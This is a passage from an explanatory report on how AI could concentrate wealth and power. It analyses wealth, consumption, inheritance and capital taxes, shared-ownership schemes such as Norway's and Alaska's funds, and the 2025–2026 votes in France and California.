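So even very rich companies remain subject to the state. Mowshowitz thinks major powers could also enforce a large wealth tax if they chose to, but doubts that voters would still control those powers once the economy and the army could run without them. Government control of AI companies protects ordinary people only as long as they can influence what the government does. When governments nationalized oil in the 1970s, they took the income from some of the most powerful companies in the world, and in many countries this helped autocrats stay in office.

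### Seizures of power and the risk of authoritarian rule

A small group might also use AI to take power suddenly rather than through decades of rising wealth. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. A group that controlled AI systems able to do those jobs would need far fewer accomplices. Its members might be leaders of a government or an AI company rather than the people with the largest fortunes. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the typical expert expected about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as now (China and Russia). If AI progress is rapid, however, the experts saw a roughly 25 percent chance of four or more, which would require at least two of today's eight large democracies to become authoritarian. They put the chance of five or more at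 5 percent.

Forecasters who gave higher estimates argued that rapid progress would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecasts use the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification, in which "authoritarian" is the lowest of four categories. A country could lose fair elections or independent courts without falling into that category, so the chance of serious damage to democracy is presumably higher than 25 percent. But nobody has a record of correctly predicting how AI affects political systems.

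Democracy was already in retreat before AI could replace many workers. Fortune (2026) reports findings from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which relies on the judgments of thousands of experts. The report counts 92 autocracies and finds that 41 percent of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic. By its measure, democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level. Democracy declined even though most of these countries still needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

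## Taxes and shared ownership proposed and adopted so far

Voters who still choose their governments can tax large fortunes or give everyone a share in the companies that profit from AI. New laws of this kind would be the clearest sign that political self-correction had begun by late 2026.

### How large a levy would have to be

Suppose everyone earns 10 percent a year on their wealth, and the rich save nine-tenths of that income while everyone else saves half. The wealth of the rich then grows by 9 percent a year and everyone else's by 5 percent, so the ratio between the two doubles about every 19 years. To keep the ratio constant, a government would have to take about 4 percent of the wealth of the rich every year, or roughly 40 percent of the income they earn on it.

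That rate applies if the government or the people it pays spend all the revenue. The rate can be much lower if the revenue becomes other people's wealth. The table assumes that the rich own 70 percent of all wealth.

| What happens to the revenue | Yearly levy on the wealth of the rich |
|---|---|
| Recipients spend all of it | 4.0% |
| Recipients save half of it | 1.8% |
| It buys shares that everyone else keeps | 1.2% |

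The required levy also rises with the return on wealth. If automation raised returns to 30 percent and saving habits stayed the same, the two growth rates would be 27 and 15 percent. The levy would then have to be 12 percent if recipients spent the revenue.

### What each tax falls on

Most governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such taxes could raise:

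maximum revenue ÷ output = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when labor's share is 20 percent. American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25 percent of output, so with labor's share at 20 percent, no tax rate on wages could raise as much.

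Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax reduces what a fortune can buy by the same proportion whether its owner spends it now or in 20 years, so it doesn't discourage saving. They estimate that a rate of about 37.5 percent would replace all American taxes. Poor people spend most of their income, so the tax helps them only if the government pays them more than the tax takes.

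But a consumption tax does little about ownership. In the levy example, the rich spend 1 percent of their wealth each year, so a 37.5 percent tax would take only about 0.27 percent of their wealth a year. The gap between their wealth and everyone else's would keep growing. Trammell argues that under full automation, a flat consumption tax would still let capital eventually become completely concentrated. Someone who worries about power would find that unacceptable, though someone who cares only about living standards might accept it.

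An inheritance tax would apply to the fortunes themselves. In the example, a tax on estates once every 30 years would need a rate of about 67 percent to offset the growth gap. Trammell expects such a tax to discourage saving less than a yearly tax would, because people seem to care less about their heirs' money than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. He suggests taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. A perpetual trust would avoid the tax unless the law covered it too.

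The most important distinction in taxing companies is between the normal return and economic rent. If investors would build a data center for a return of 8 percent a year and it earns 20 percent, the first 8 points are the normal return and the other 12 are rent. Investors would still build if the rent were taxed, but a tax on the normal return may stop them. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because an investor who backs ten startups and loses everything on nine needs an enormous return on the tenth to earn a normal return overall.

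A tax on owning chips or robots falls on the normal return as well as any rent, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for a later stage in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they produce instead of selling it to people. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then raise little revenue. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. Setting this tax is like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. The 4 percent levy above matches this rate only by coincidence, because it was calculated from the difference between two growth rates.

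Some economists would tax the tokens that AI models process. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends this as a kind of consumption tax, and Korinek and Lockwood agree if only final users pay it. Growiec and colleagues think its effect on inequality would fade, because they expect AI software to become so plentiful that nearly all income goes to the owners of the chips and robots that run it, or to workers if their labor is still required. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the same three economists find that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which they think could happen soon.

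Governments could also tax the people who build AI. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), AI raises the pay of AI engineers faster than output and lowers the pay of workers it can replace. Taxing the engineers can make up those workers' losses and still leave every worker better off than before AI. If a single company controls AI, a tax on its profits at first raises too little to compensate the replaced workers, but eventually raises enough by itself. Jackson and Kanik assume that taxing wages doesn't discourage anyone from working. Their model also leaves out capital, so it shows how to share earnings but not wealth.

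### Giving people shares instead of money

Under "universal basic capital", everyone would have a right to part of the income from capital. Of the policies that Growiec and colleagues compare, only this one directly changes who owns capital. Their framework holds ownership constant under the others, though a heavy capital tax would slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

A government can buy shares or require companies to hand them over. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for an equity tax that would make the public a part-owner of generative AI companies. If a company with 100 shares issues five more to the government, the public owns 4.8 percent of it. Even a company with no profits can pay such a tax. A plan by M.B. Garman would put part of large companies' value into a public fund and give everyone equal "supershares". Basing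 each company's contribution on its domestic sales would give it less reason to move abroad.

Growiec and colleagues warn that ownership could become concentrated again unless people are barred from selling or accumulating these holdings. Korinek and Lockwood favor acquiring public stakes early, as insurance. The public would share in AI profits if they turn out to be huge, and if they don't, the government would not have discouraged investment with a heavy tax. Waiting could be expensive, as it was for small investors who bought Anthropic's shares only after private backers had multiplied their money.

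| Policy | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | Workers, while investment raises wages; owners, after full automation | Slows the growth of large fortunes |
| Inheritance tax | Heirs | Reduces fortunes once a generation |
| Consumption tax | People who spend | Little |
| Tax on owning compute | AI companies and their customers | Little, unless the revenue buys shares |
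| Public or individual stakes | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | Spreads it directly |

### Whether a capital tax would hurt workers

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They prefer it to a consumption tax because it would spread ownership and the power that comes with it. They admit that it would lower the growth rate, because growth in an automated economy comes from accumulating machines and the tax would discourage saving.

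Albrecht objects that the tax would hurt workers during the long period in which the economy still needs them. If a tax pushes the after-tax return below what savers require, they invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn more. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their money abroad, but they could still spend the money instead of investing it.

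An example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose savers want a 4 percent return after tax and equipment loses 10 percent of its value each year, so a machine has to earn 14 percent. A 20 percent tax on the profit left after depreciation raises the required return to 15 percent. If capital receives 40 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution is 1, wages eventually fall by 4.5 percent. Workers lose 2.7 percent of the economy's original output, but the tax raises only 2.5 percent, so they would be slightly worse off on average even if they received all the revenue. Equal payments to everyone would still help people with low wages or none.

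The percentage loss in wages grows as capital's share of income rises. Each 1 percent increase in what a machine has to earn lowers wages by about 0.7 percent when capital receives 40 percent of income, and by 2.3 percent when it receives 70 percent. A capital tax could therefore lower wages the most when automation is far advanced but incomplete.

Under full automation, wages no longer depend on how many robots there are, so a tax that discourages investment slows growth but doesn't lower wages. Albrecht is right until additional machines stop raising pay, after which Trammell and Patel are right. In Korinek and Suh's model of automation, that point can come when machines do about nine-tenths of all tasks.

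Even before then, Albrecht's argument applies only to the normal return, so it doesn't rule out taxing rents, which may make up much of the profit on scarce AI chips, or land, whose supply a tax cannot reduce. But taxing land and other natural resources could raise at most the roughly 5 percent of income that they earn. Korinek and Lockwood also advise against taxing the normal return while governments can still raise enough from consumption. Waiting for full automation is politically risky because owners might by then be too powerful to tax.

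### Capital flight and the global minimum tax

A country that taxes capital more than other countries do may lose it. Investors rarely move a factory abroad, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell gives the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, then at a 5 percent return it takes about eight years for that country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country. At a 30 percent return, it takes about a year and a half. The shift is faster when equipment quickly goes out of date, because the investor doesn't replace it in the high-tax country.

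Today a tax haven can attract company profits on paper, but its real economy stays small because it has few workers. Larger countries can therefore punish it at little cost to themselves. Automated factories would not need local workers, so Trammell thinks a haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

The main international defense so far is the global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. It sets a minimum tax rate of 15 percent on the profits of multinational companies with yearly revenue above €750 million. If a company makes $1 billion in profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, other countries can collect up to another $100 million.

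In January 2026, the countries participating in the global minimum tax agreed to exempt American-headquartered groups from the two rules that let other countries collect the difference when a group's profits are taxed below 15 percent. Each country can still charge those groups 15 percent on profits earned within its borders. But Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all American, so the minimum tax is weakest for the companies most relevant to AI-driven concentration of wealth and power.

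The minimum tax also exempts profit equal to a percentage of the value of a company's payroll, buildings and equipment. That percentage is due to fall to 5 percent by 2033. At that rate, a $50 billion data center could earn $2.5 billion a year before the minimum applied. The tax applies to companies' profits, so it doesn't stop rich people from moving to countries with lower personal taxes.

### Shared ownership in Norway and Alaska

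Norway has shown that a government can tax rents heavily without driving investors away. It takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits and lets them deduct most of their investment immediately. The state in effect pays much of the cost of a new oil field and receives much of the proceeds, so a field that was worth developing before tax is usually still worth developing after it.

Norway's government has put oil money into its sovereign wealth fund since 1996, and the fund now owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Under its spending rule, the government may spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, or more than $9,000 per citizen. It spends this money on public services instead of sending people checks. Norwegians cannot sell their part of the fund, which meets Growiec and colleagues' condition for shared capital.

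Alaska also invests oil money, but every year since 1982 it has paid part of the income directly to residents, including children. The fund held about $80 billion in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per resident, and the dividend that year was $1,000. The dividend has proved less secure than the fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could decide each year how much to pay.

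Both places started with publicly owned oil, whereas an AI fund would have to take or buy shares from their current owners. A small stake would not support many people yet. If Americans jointly owned a tenth of Nvidia and received that share of its profits at the latest rate, each would get about $77 a year.

### Votes on large fortunes in France and California

The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed a minimum tax in France for people with more than €100 million. Anyone whose taxes came to less than 2 percent of their wealth would pay the difference. The National Assembly passed it in February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, but the Senate rejected it that June. In October 2025 the Assembly rejected it as a budget amendment, by 228 votes to 172.

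The left proposed the Zucman tax again in 2026, but the Assembly rejected several versions on October 16, along with a return of France's old wealth tax (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman*, 2026). The debate was already aimed at the coming presidential election, according to Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026). Even if the tax had passed, it probably would not have lasted, because the Assembly later rejected the budget's whole revenue section (Journal du Net, *L'Assemblée nationale rejette la partie recettes du budget*, 2026). In November the Senate's right and center majority rejected the 2 percent tax again (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026).

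A 2 percent tax would have slowed concentration without stopping it. In the levy example, the ratio of the wealth of the rich to everyone else's would double every 40 years instead of every 19, assuming the rich had paid no tax before.

In November 2026, California voted on a larger, one-time tax. Proposition 40 would have taken 5 percent of the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. The health care workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. The measure lost by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in the count reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). The $378 million was less than 0.4 percent of what the union expected the tax to raise. Governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union and Planned Parenthood's California organization also opposed the measure, so the spending may not have decided the result.

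Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. A one-time tax gives people little reason to leave afterward unless they expect another, which would be reasonable because the union plans to try again in 2028. In the levy example, a single 5 percent levy offsets only about 16 months of the faster growth of the largest fortunes.

The same voters also passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had put on the ballot in response to the tax (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and legislators cannot override it. California's wealthiest residents thus used an ordinary election to protect their position, but voters can still repeal the ban.

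Taxes on high incomes did much better. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and that Colorado adopted higher rates for higher incomes, including 8.4 percent above $1 million. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on people with incomes over $1 million. Californians indefinitely extended a tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000.

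These votes are the best evidence that a political correction has begun, but they hardly affect the main source of AI fortunes, which is rising share values. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion has no taxable income from that gain until the founder sells them. A wealth tax would apply to the gain before then, but neither France nor California adopted one.

### Accounts for American children

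The most direct American attempt to spread ownership is the Trump account, an investment account for children that Congress created in July 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028, and the money goes into funds that hold American stocks. Families can add up to $5,000 a year.

At a return of 5 percent after inflation, the government's $1,000 contribution would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose family also added $5,000 every year would have about $143,000. The program gives every eligible child some capital, but it could widen the gap between children from rich and poor families. Total government spending on it is also small. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so the contributions cost roughly $3.6 billion a year, a thousandth of Nvidia's market value in November 2026.

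### What the public and the AI companies want

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, experts strongly favored targeted help such as retraining, while the American public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. According to Growiec and colleagues, no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income.

AI companies have endorsed higher taxes in general terms. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI. These statements are not binding, and the effect of any such tax would depend on its rates and exemptions.

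Korinek and Lockwood also list windfall clauses, in which a company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and gave anything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. The company dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit instead received a stake of about a quarter of the company. That stake may become very valuable, but the public has no legal claim on it like the one Norwegians have on their fund.

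Governments have often been slow to change taxes after the economy changed. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) describes the welfare state, modern income taxes and value-added taxes as responses, some of them belated, to major economic shifts. So the failures of 2025 and 2026 don't show that governments will never tax AI wealth more heavily. But some of the steepest earlier tax increases came during the world wars, and all the earlier increases came while governments still needed their people to work.
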